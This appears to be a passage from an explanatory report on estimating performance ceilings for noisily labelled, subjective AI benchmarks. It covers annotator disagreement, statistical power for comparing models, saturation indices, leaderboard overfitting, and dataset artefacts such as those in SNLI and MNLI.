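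Both papers also apply the method to a contested judgment, whether the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts a paper. In the earlier one, the researchers converted each submission's average review score into a probability of acceptance, then averaged the smaller of the probabilities of acceptance and rejection across submissions. The estimated lowest possible error ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. This calculation treats two submissions with the same average score as equally likely to be accepted. A predictor that used the reviews themselves might distinguish between them, so the estimate is a limit only for predictors that use the average score alone.

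*Practical estimation* gives an extreme example of this problem. Suppose half the items are clearly positive, half are clearly negative, and every item has a soft label of 50%. These soft labels are calibrated, in that half of the items labelled 50% are positive, but they give an estimated least error of 50% when the true value is zero. The paper therefore adjusts the soft labels with isotonic calibration, which fits them to one actual label per item while preserving their order. This works if the original soft labels rank the items correctly, even if the probabilities are wrong.

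### Simulating annotators

Another approach is to simulate how well people would score. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, did this for 343 web pages that annotators had rated on a four-step scale from "clearly non-controversial" to "very controversial". Researchers had measured systems on these pages by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random controversial page above a random uncontroversial one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The original system scored 0.743 and the best published one 0.856.

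Each simulation uses one rule to turn a page's recorded labels into a right answer and another to produce the prediction an imaginary person would make. Foley ran six combinations 10,000 times each:

| Imaginary person's prediction | Right answer | Median AUC | Middle 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the page's labels at random | Average of the page's labels | 0.890 | 0.862–0.917 |
| One of the page's labels at random | Most controversial label anyone gave | 0.874 | 0.846–0.900 |
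| One of the page's labels at random | One of the page's labels at random | 0.852 | 0.818–0.884 |
| Right answer, altered by typical confusions between labels | One of the page's labels at random | 0.836 | 0.794–0.875 |
| Random label, altered by typical confusions | Random label, altered by typical confusions | 0.725 | 0.674–0.774 |
| Right answer, disputed with probability 36% | Average of the page's labels | 0.639 | 0.593–0.685 |

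The best published score, 0.856, is close to the median score when the prediction and the right answer are both random labels. Foley concluded that the improvement from 0.743 to 0.856 was believable but that the dataset was now exhausted. He argued that researchers should be sceptical of any higher score on it until they had collected more labels.

This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of simulation. The simulation with the lowest median assumes that labels are disputed at the same rate on every page, as if a page that everyone found harmless were as doubtful as a contested one. Under that assumption, even the original system's score would be implausibly high. In the most optimistic simulation, 95% of runs scored above 0.862, so a system at 0.856 would still have room to improve. But that simulation overestimates the ceiling, because the simulated person's label is also included in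 the average used as the correct answer.

Drawing from the recorded labels also reintroduces the bias caused by having few annotators. If people are evenly divided between two labels and a page has three votes, two random draws with replacement from those votes match two thirds of the time on average, while two new annotators would agree only half the time.

The simulations estimate how well people would score. That isn't a ceiling for models, so a model that matches a simulated person may still have room to improve. The small number of pages is a better reason for Foley's caution, because it makes a small improvement hard to distinguish from luck.

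### Removing annotators' self-contradictions

Neither approach separates slips from genuine disagreement. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to do so for Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. Four to ten annotators labelled each comment, and about 100,000 labels came from people who had seen the same comment more than once. Gordon and colleagues wanted to recover each annotator's stable opinion, defined as the label that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

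Suppose an annotator departs from their stable opinion with probability f each time. They contradict themselves if exactly one of two answers is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction r is:

r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.176. Gordon and colleagues calculated f separately for comments with different levels of disagreement, since people waver more on contested comments. They then corrected the recorded shares. If a share p of the labels are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is:

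p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

A 60–40 vote becomes about 65–35. If the minority's share is smaller than f, the method counts all the minority votes as slips and treats the comment as unanimous.

Gordon and colleagues then took a hypothetical model that always gives the majority label, which would be perfect by the usual scoring rule, and scored it against individuals' stable opinions. They repeated the test on four other tasks. For datasets without repeat labels, they estimated f by using a technique from recommender systems to predict each annotator's labels from patterns across annotators, and counted failed predictions as slips.

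| Task | Measure | Raw individual labels | Slips estimated from repeat labels | Slips estimated from annotator patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.806 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | – | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | – | 99.7% |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | – | 91.1% |

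The best published toxicity model had an AUC of 0.95 against the majority labels, but even a model that always matched the majority reached only 0.73 against individuals. A real model that Gordon and colleagues trained scored 0.973 against the majority and 0.726 against individuals. The lower scores mean that many people would reject the majority's decisions, not that the models were worse at predicting the majority than reported. Disagreement was far less of a problem for word meanings. It was also milder for object recognition, where a model that always matched the majority would still contradict about 9% of the estimated stable opinions.

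Gordon and colleagues describe the majority predictor's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy, if the estimated shares are right, but not of AUC, which depends on how well a model ranks comments from least to most toxic. The majority predictor only answers yes or no, so it ranks a comment that 40% of people find toxic the same as one that nobody does. In the running example, if the recorded vote shares matched the population's exactly, the majority predictor would have an AUC of 0.88 against individual annotators, while a model that gave each comment's exact share would reach 0.96. The figure of 0.73 for toxicity is therefore probably too low a ceiling on AUC.

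The estimate of slips is also uncertain. Changing how the researchers estimated f moved the toxicity result from 0.734 to 0.806. To check the method, they took 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, and treated each such annotator's most frequent answer as their stable opinion. The correction brought accuracy only 27% closer to the value based on these opinions, and AUC 36% closer. Gordon and colleagues add that someone who wavers may find either answer acceptable, in which case counting one as wrong is too harsh.

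### A range of ceilings for emotion labels

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined how much the ceiling depends on such choices. The main dataset was GoEmotions, which has 57,828 texts, each labelled by an average of 3.4 annotators using 27 emotions and "neutral". Inoshita grouped the labels into seven categories and compared several estimates of the lowest possible error in predicting one annotator's label.

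Treating the recorded votes as exact shares gave an estimated lowest achievable error of 25.8%. NSB, a Bayesian method that allows for variation a few votes can miss, gave 39.1%. Inoshita's own method gave 37.9%. It uses the whole dataset to find common patterns of disagreement, such as near-unanimous texts or texts that divide people between particular emotions, and interprets the few votes on each text in light of those patterns. A widely used public classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it could cut its errors by a third according to the simple estimate but had no room to improve according to NSB.

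Inoshita also tested the methods on artificial datasets whose lowest possible error was known to be 26.1%. With three annotators per item, the simple estimate was 7.2 percentage points too low on average and NSB was 6.4 points too high. Inoshita's method was off by 0.1 points, but the artificial data came from the same family of distributions that it assumes, so it may do worse on real data. The true value was between the simple estimate and NSB in all 100 datasets. In another field, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that common methods put the ceiling too low for models that predict brain activity.

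#### Separating the ceiling from the score

Using the same votes to estimate the ceiling and to score a model is circular. If annotators in general are evenly divided on a comment and three of them vote, a predictor that copies the majority matches 75% of those three votes on average, but only 50% of new annotators' labels. Inoshita therefore split each text's annotators at random into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to score the classifier. Inoshita treats a classifier score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is wrong, test labels have leaked or the scoring rules don't match, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

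Inoshita then divided the least possible error by the classifier's actual error to find the irreducible share, the fraction of its error that no model with the same input could remove. This ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and on whether Inoshita first removed estimated annotation noise. A share above 1 is impossible, since it would mean the classifier made fewer errors than the best possible model. The classifier's accuracy was about 61%, and the estimated ceiling ranged from 60% to 85%.

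#### What survives the rule for claims

Inoshita accepted a claim only if it held under every estimator, at the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval, and whether the emotions were grouped into seven categories or four. It also had to hold when the simple estimate was combined with noise removal, which gives the lowest irreducible share. Across different random splits and noise-removal settings, the lowest share was 0.3375. The only claim to pass was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible.

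The lower bound is conservative by design. When Inoshita generated data with the same numbers of annotators as GoEmotions and a known noise rate of 21%, the method estimated a noise rate of about 38% because it counted some genuine disagreement as noise. It therefore estimated the lowest possible error as 21.6%, when the true figure was 37.3%. The real irreducible share on GoEmotions could likewise be much higher than a third, but these data are not enough to determine how much higher.

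Comparing several classifiers doesn't settle the matter either. Three fine-tuned models, one considerably larger than the others, had errors between 38.2% and 38.8%. By Inoshita's estimator, all three were at the ceiling. We would expect this if the ceiling were real, but also if the models shared a limitation. The only general-purpose language model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model that was given just eight examples, so we can't infer much from its 52.6% error about what current models could do.

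#### Irony and offensiveness

Inoshita found a similar spread on two datasets with about five annotators per item. The irreducible share of a public classifier's error ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 for irony and from 0.41 to 0.64 for offensiveness. Neither classifier had been fine-tuned on the dataset it was tested on. Fine-tuning would probably reduce the errors, so a larger share of the remaining error would be irreducible.

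Before noise removal, irony seemed harder to predict than offensiveness, with the lowest achievable error at least 20.6% for irony and 17.3% for offensiveness. Afterwards the figures were almost equal, at 13.9% and 13.7%. Inoshita concludes that much of the raw disagreement is annotation noise. But the method overestimated noise in the GoEmotions test, so it may have removed genuine disagreement here too. Sandri and colleagues also found that carelessness explained very few disagreements over offensive tweets, which is another reason for caution.

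#### Comparison with the direct method

Inoshita also turned each emotion into a yes-or-no question and used the direct method, which averages the smaller share of the votes. The average minimum error was 2.7%, the same as when the votes are treated as exact. Correcting for the small number of annotators raised the estimate to 3.7%, and NSB raised it to 11.2%.

These low figures make the task look easier than it is. The corrected least error for "grief" is 0.33%, but annotators used that label only about 0.3% of the time, so a model that never predicted grief would do about as well. For "neutral", a model that always answered "no" would be wrong about 26% of the time, compared with about 22% for the best possible model.

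### What a ceiling is relative to

Inoshita states that a ceiling applies to a particular population of annotators, with particular instructions, input and labels. Changing any of these can change the ceiling. For example, merging the seven emotion categories into four lowered the NSB estimate of the minimum possible error from 39.1% to 32.8%.

An apparent case of a model beating the ceiling shows the importance of the input. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* estimated the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after dividing the categories into two groups. An image model's error was below the estimated minimum for all four divisions tried. The researchers suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set, but its error was still below the minimum on a new set of images.

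The likely explanation is a mismatch between two sets of labels. The makers of CIFAR-10 had found the photographs by searching for category names, so the original labels drew on more than the images. The estimate of the minimum error used labels from about 50 other people per image, who saw only 32-by-32-pixel versions and were less certain. When the researchers scored the model against these people's labels, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum. On a set of clothing images, they avoided the mismatch by using the same annotators' labels to estimate the minimum and to score the model. The estimated minimum was 3.5% and the model's error was 3.9%, so there was little room to improve.

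Labels can also measure something other than what the model is meant to predict. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) presents a dataset for detecting whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. An automatic rule first labelled a pause "unfinished" if it fell within one segment of the transcript. A human listener agreed with only 44.4% of these labels. The rule in effect tested whether the speaker carried on talking, whereas the listener judged whether the sentence was complete, so both could be right when a speaker finished one sentence and started another. Estimating a ceiling from their disagreement would have treated the difference between these two criteria as noise.

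Santhoshkumar relabelled the dataset using a language model that listened to the audio, and estimated that 97.1% of the new labels were correct. He warns against treating this as a hard ceiling, because it rests on one person's judgments of 197 clips. But his best model scored 86.1%, so there would be room for improvement even if the estimate were several points too high. Such a rough estimate is much less useful when scores are close to the ceiling, which is when researchers most want to know whether a benchmark is saturated.

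If the reference is an average of several people's ratings, the ceiling also depends on how many people rated each item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's judgments of how safe images look with the average human rating. The highest expected correlation is about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.74 with the study's average of 7.4 ratings, and 0.87 with twenty. The model's correlation of 0.26 is therefore about 35% of the ceiling with 7.4 ratings, but would be about 70% if each image had one rating.

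A model that can identify the annotator may exceed even a correct ceiling for predicting a random annotator's label. If annotators split evenly on a comment, a model with information about each person's views could in principle predict every label correctly. Inoshita notes that the training data for the classifiers tested on GoEmotions may have included other labels by the same annotators. The classifiers could therefore have learned something about those people's habits as well as about emotions.

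## How small an improvement can a small, noisily labelled dataset show?

Even if the research group knew the exact ceiling for its 500 comments, it might not be able to tell whether a model scoring 86% was better than one scoring 84%. Another 500 comments from the same forums would give both models slightly different scores and could reverse their order. Wrong labels add to the problem by shrinking the differences between models' scores.

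### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model is right on a share a of all the comments the group might have collected. Its score on a random n of them will typically miss a by about one standard error:

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

For a = 0.86 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so a score of 86% is compatible with a true accuracy from 83% to 89%. Halving that range would take four times as many comments.

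If the group tested the two models on different sets of 500 comments, the standard error of the difference would be 2.26 points, and a gap would have to exceed 4.4 points to be convincing. Testing both on the same comments is more precise, because an easy or hard set then affects both. Only the comments that exactly one model gets right separate them. If the first model alone is right on b comments and the second alone on c, then:

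difference = (b − c) / n

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A score of 86% against 84% means that b − c = 10. How convincing that is depends on how often the models differ:

| Comments only one model gets right | Split | SE of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–0 | 0.63 points | 3.2 |
| 30 | 20–10 | 1.09 points | 1.8 |
| 50 | 30–20 | 1.41 points | 1.4 |
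| 128 | 69–59 | 2.26 points | 0.9 |

The last row shows what we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. The two-point gap passes the usual significance threshold of 1.96 only if the models differ on 26 comments or fewer. For this reason *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which adds more noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired comparison on a 164-item test needs a gap of about 8 points. Averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, but repeated answers to the same comment should not be counted as if each came from a new comment. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for such repetition can be more than three times those usually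 reported.

A true gap exactly at the threshold would still go undetected half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g, the group needs roughly:

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of comments that only one model gets right. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 is the extra margin for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With d = 6%, a two-point gap requires about 1,170 comments and a one-point gap about 4,700. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes reporting the actual test size divided by the required one. For the two-point gap, the group's ratio would be 0.43.

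### What label errors add

As shown earlier, random label errors at a rate e multiply the gap between two models by 1 − 2e. With two possible labels, exactly one model matches the recorded label whenever the models disagree, so the errors change which model is scored as correct but not the number of comments on which their scores differ. Suppose the models disagree on 30 comments and the better model is right on 20 of them. If e = 0.2, the better model will be scored as correct on 18 on average and the other model on 12. The gap falls from ten comments to six, while the standard error hardly changes.

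The required number of comments therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². At e = 0.2 this is 2.8, so detecting the two-point gap takes about 3,260 comments instead of 1,170. The factor is 1.6 at e = 0.1 and 25 at e = 0.4.

The label error rate matters only on comments where the models disagree. These comments are probably more contested than average, since models tend to do worst where people disagree. If 35% of the labels on those comments were wrong, the group would need 11 times as many comments, even if its labels were fairly reliable overall.

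A majority vote of three annotators lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, so the group needs only about 1,870 comments. But that takes 5,600 labels, compared with 3,260 if each comment gets one label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when the total number of labels is large enough, the best way to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label each for as many items as possible. A vote of three increases the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by at most half, whereas using the same labels on three times as many items reduces the standard error by a factor of 1.73. For smaller numbers of labels, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception.

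The proof defines the correct label as the one most annotators would give, and it assumes that labels are no more likely to be wrong when the better model is right. Friendly banter that annotators mistake for abuse could break this assumption. One label per item is also a poor choice if unlabelled items are expensive or if the group wants to know a model's exact accuracy. Dorner and Hardt still advise collecting several labels on a small initial sample, to learn where annotators disagree and improve the instructions.

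### Noisy labels in the training set

The same factor appears when a model learns from noisy labels. A simple learning method might try a fixed list of rules and keep the one that matches the most training labels. It has to distinguish the best rule from slightly worse ones, which is the same problem as comparing two models on a test set. In their 1988 analysis of randomly flipped labels, Angluin and Laird gave a sufficient number of training examples that grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². By this measure, 1,500 comments with 20% wrong labels are about as useful as 540 correctly labelled ones. Taking a majority vote of three labels per comment raises this to about 940.

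These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so they don't predict how a particular neural network will do. But they do suggest another reason scores might flatten. The 1,500 training comments could be too few and too noisily labelled to get any model trained on them much past 86%, even if the ceiling on the test set is 94%. The group could check by training on 375, 750 and then all 1,500 comments. If the score is still climbing at the end, more training data would probably raise it further. A language model that works from written instructions alone doesn't have this particular limit.

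The benefit of repeated labels is less clear for training than for testing. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found that classifiers often become more accurate when trained on more examples with one noisy label each. They add that repeated labels can be very important, depending on the annotators' accuracy, the budget and how flexible the classifier is. Dorner and Hardt cite later evidence that single labels also work better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels.

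### More items or more ratings per item?

The advice to collect one label per item applies to accuracy against the majority view. Collecting more labels per item can be better when models are scored on how closely they predict the whole range of opinion. If 70% of people find a comment offensive, the share estimated from three annotators has a standard error of 26 points, compared with 5 points for 100 annotators. If a model predicted 60%, its error would be detectable only with the larger sample.

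Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this trade-off with seven datasets, including ratings of offensive tweets, abusive conversations with chatbots and product reviews. No dataset had enough ratings per item to test it directly, so they fitted statistical distributions to the real ratings and simulated new ones. One simulated model drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters. The other model's average response to each item was shifted up or down by a random amount. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reliably show the difference between the two models.

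When the measure was the distance between the models' average responses and the human averages, and the shift was at most 0.1, the required total ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings. In six of the seven datasets, collecting 100 ratings per item gave the best result. A set of tweets about Brexit required 100,000 ratings, but the real dataset has 1,120 tweets with six ratings each. Toxic comments required only 2,000 ratings, but at 100 per item that means 20 comments, which are too few to represent everything a content filter has to judge.

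The simulation also favours repeated ratings in a way that may not apply to ordinary classifiers. Each simulated model gives as many responses per item as the human raters do, so adding ratings also makes the models' averages steadier. A classifier that always outputs the same probability for a given item has no variation to average out.

In a follow-up, *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) compared scoring rules directly, using categories instead of numerical ratings. The worse model's label probabilities mixed 70% human opinion with 30% noise. The table gives the smallest budget that revealed the difference, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets. Total variation measures how far a model's label shares are from the human ones.

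| Source of the simulated labels | Accuracy against the most common label | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

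For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best except when there were 12 categories. In one simulation based on the toxic comments, with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model won 86% of the time when each item had one rating, but only 65% of the time when each had ten. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend more items for testing agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough, but that depends on how much the models differ, and two leading models may be much closer than the simulated pair.

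These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, a strict annotator may label hundreds of comments, and adding comments for the same person to label won't average out that strictness. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling raters as well as items from real datasets. The toxic comments came in batches of 20, each rated by the same people. When the resampling kept these batches intact, the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On the chatbot conversations, where the difference between the models was smaller, it rose from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the largest number tested.

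In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how reliably human ratings rank real translation systems. Three professional translators marked the errors in every system's translation of each of 181 documents. The team then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study would give the same result about which systems were better. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In the English–Chinese data, two raters' rankings of the systems correlated at only 0.29 on a single document, but at 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

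Riley and colleagues also strongly recommend giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater, so that a harsh rater lowers every system's score instead of only some. They caution that the best number of ratings could differ for other tasks.

### Measuring saturation across benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues use the standard error to turn their definition of saturation into an index between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and calculate:

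SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff)

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. By default, the effective test size, n_eff, is the square root of the actual number of items, which stops a few huge benchmarks from dominating the comparison.

This choice can greatly change the index. Suppose the top model scores 85% and the fifth scores 82% on 10,000 items. The default formula treats the test as having only 100 items, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points and an index of 0.72, or high saturation. With all 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.52 points and the index is almost zero. By ordinary statistical standards, the test easily separates these two models.

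For the 500 comments, with top scores of 86% and 84%, the index is 0.97 by default and 0.46 when calculated with the full test size. Both versions also use the formula for models tested on separate items, so neither has the extra precision of a paired comparison.

Akhtar and colleagues surveyed 60 benchmarks and found 29 saturated, 14 of them in the "very high" saturation category. When they used the full test size instead of the default test size, the benchmarks ranked similarly (correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The survey is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

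In a joint analysis of the benchmarks' properties, age and test size were most consistently associated with saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% of those under two years old to 55% of those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

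Several common safeguards made no clear difference. Open-ended questions were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but there were only four of them, or eight in another version of Akhtar and colleagues' paper, which is too few to show that keeping test sets private doesn't help. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were 16 months younger on average. Expert-made benchmarks seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

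The index treats the top score as the ceiling, so it can't be used to distinguish a limit set by the labels from a limit of the models. Label noise can also raise the index even if the models stay the same. Suppose the best model is truly right on 95% of the 500 comments and the fifth-best on 90%. With correct labels, the index would be 0.67, or moderate. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, the expected scores would fall to 77% and 74%, and the index would rise to 0.95.

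### Repeated use of the same test set

Each standard error above describes a single score or comparison. The top score on a leaderboard is the highest of many, so chance has probably raised it. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 88% on average on the 500 comments. With 100 models, the best will score about 89%.

Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If each pair of the 100 models differs on only 30 comments, the expected best score is about 87%. The record would still rise by about three quarters of a point as the number of submissions grew from ten to 100, even though no model was better than the first. A team that tries many versions of one model and reports the best raises its score in the same way. The winning model is partly lucky in matching chance votes by the annotators, so its score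 can exceed even a correctly estimated ceiling.

Dorner and Hardt calculate how many models a test can safely compare. If the test has 1,500 items with one label each, the labels are right 75% of the time and the models are about as accurate, they can guarantee a 95% chance of picking the best of about 17 models, provided it is ten points ahead of the rest. Detecting a lead half that size would require roughly four times as many items.

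Developers may also use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, gradually fitting their models to the test set. Dorner and Hardt cite a study that tried to measure this effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Models scored lower on a new test set built by the original procedure, but their ranking stayed very stable. Photograph labels are less contested than judgments of offensiveness, so rankings on a small, subjective test may be less robust. One proposed safeguard is to publish a new model's score on the leaderboard only if it is substantially better than the previous best, which gives developers less information for fitting their models to the test set.

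## What can a model learn from such labels besides the concept?

A model can learn the mistakes that many annotators make on the same kinds of comment. Unlike random label noise, these mistakes can be predicted from the text, so a model that learns them gets a higher score. This advantage can persist when other people relabel the test comments, because many of them make the same mistakes, whereas a lead gained by luck will disappear.

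Suppose annotators mislabel 20 of 100 comments. Ten of these are random errors. The other ten are friendly banter that the annotators, as in the earlier example, call offensive because it contains swear words. A model that has learned only the target concept classifies all 100 comments correctly but scores 80. If it also learns the annotators' habit, it gets the banter wrong but its score rises to 90, which is the ceiling on these labels. Only a model that shares the habit can reach that ceiling. A model with the habit that also missed eight correctly labelled insults would score 82, still more than the model that classifies every comment correctly.

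Collecting more votes would not solve this. If three people with the same habit voted on each comment, random slips would spoil about three gold labels instead of ten. The first two models would score about 87 and 97, so learning the habit would still add ten points.

### Why agreement figures can miss the problem

Researchers have long treated labels as reliable if kappa is at least 0.8, and as tolerable down to 0.67. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested this rule by simulation, since the true labels of real data are unknown. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one true label, and corrupted the labels to simulate an annotator's errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with corrupted labels, then scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. They repeated this with 200 levels of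 error and eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

When the annotator's errors were random, the network did not learn them, and it was more accurate than its score suggested. When the annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas its score was higher than its true accuracy. If the feature predicted the true label very strongly, the score was too high only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderately predictive feature it was too high at kappas that researchers commonly accept, and with a weakly predictive one it could be too high above 0.8. This matters for subjective benchmarks, where the text may be only a weak guide to the label.

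Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking whether one annotator's label predicts the other's on the items where they disagree. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. The check doesn't work when there are only two possible labels, because on a disputed comment one annotator's label always determines the other's. The research group could instead compare how often each annotator uses the label "offensive". In the running example, A and B each use it 150 times, but their counts could also match if they shared a bad habit.

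Labelling errors can also form a pattern without any annotator favouring a label. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, divide items into easy ones, on which annotators agree, and hard ones, which they effectively label at random. The hard items probably resemble one another, so the noise is concentrated in one kind of text, and a classifier trained on these labels may misjudge easy items. They had shown elsewhere that, for one popular learning method, this damage need not shrink as the dataset grows. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with another annotator's.

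Keeping only the items on which annotators agree removes less noise than one might expect. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.8, up to 125 of those agreements could be random guesses that happened to match.

### Wording that comes from the task

A model can raise its score by learning a regularity in the dataset, even if every label is correct. This is easiest to see where annotators write part of the text. To make SNLI, one of the inference datasets described earlier, workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018).

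The task is to compare two sentences, so such a partial-input baseline should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. The baseline scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets.

The workers had found quick ways to write sentences. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They made neutral sentences by adding a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". For true sentences, they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". Half the sentences with at least 12 words were neutral, so length was also a clue to the label. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of a true sentence described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors.

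Gururangan and colleagues then scored three of the best models of the time separately on the items that the simple classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. On SNLI, the strongest model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They conclude that the models relied heavily on artefacts. However, the second group probably contains a higher proportion of wrong gold labels and odd sentences, so a model that ignored artefacts might also do worse on it.

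The same pattern appears when language models write the sentences instead of workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the SNLI workers' instructions and a third of the training captions. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the labels from the new sentences alone. Their shorter paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), reports accuracies of 96% for sentences by GPT-4, 91% for Llama-2 and 86% for Mistral, compared with 72% for sentences by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

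In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones, so careless labelling was not the problem. A classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 used many of the same patterns more regularly. All three models date from 2023, and nobody had filtered their output, so a dataset made with newer models and careful checks might have weaker artefacts.

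### The habits of particular annotators

If a few people produce most of a dataset, a model can learn their personal habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this in MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA examples.

In the first experiment, BERT received the writer's identity along with each example. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance. The writer's identity therefore helps on at least two of the datasets, but a model in normal use would have to identify the writer from the text.

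Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators of each dataset. Its F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. It reached 0.8 for the most productive annotator of OpenBookQA, but stayed below 0.5 for all five on MNLI.

The last experiment tested BERT on the work of annotators who were absent from the training data. For each dataset, the researchers held out five groups of five less productive annotators, one group at a time, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a gain of 6.5 points to a loss of 9.5, but it varied so much between runs that it supports few conclusions. On MNLI, the change ranged from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.6.

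Some annotators may just write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator's examples at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size the same. This should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both sets of questions. It hardly changed on MNLI, so the differences between MNLI's annotators seem to come mostly from difficulty. MNLI is also far larger, with about 400,000 examples, and depends less on a few people.

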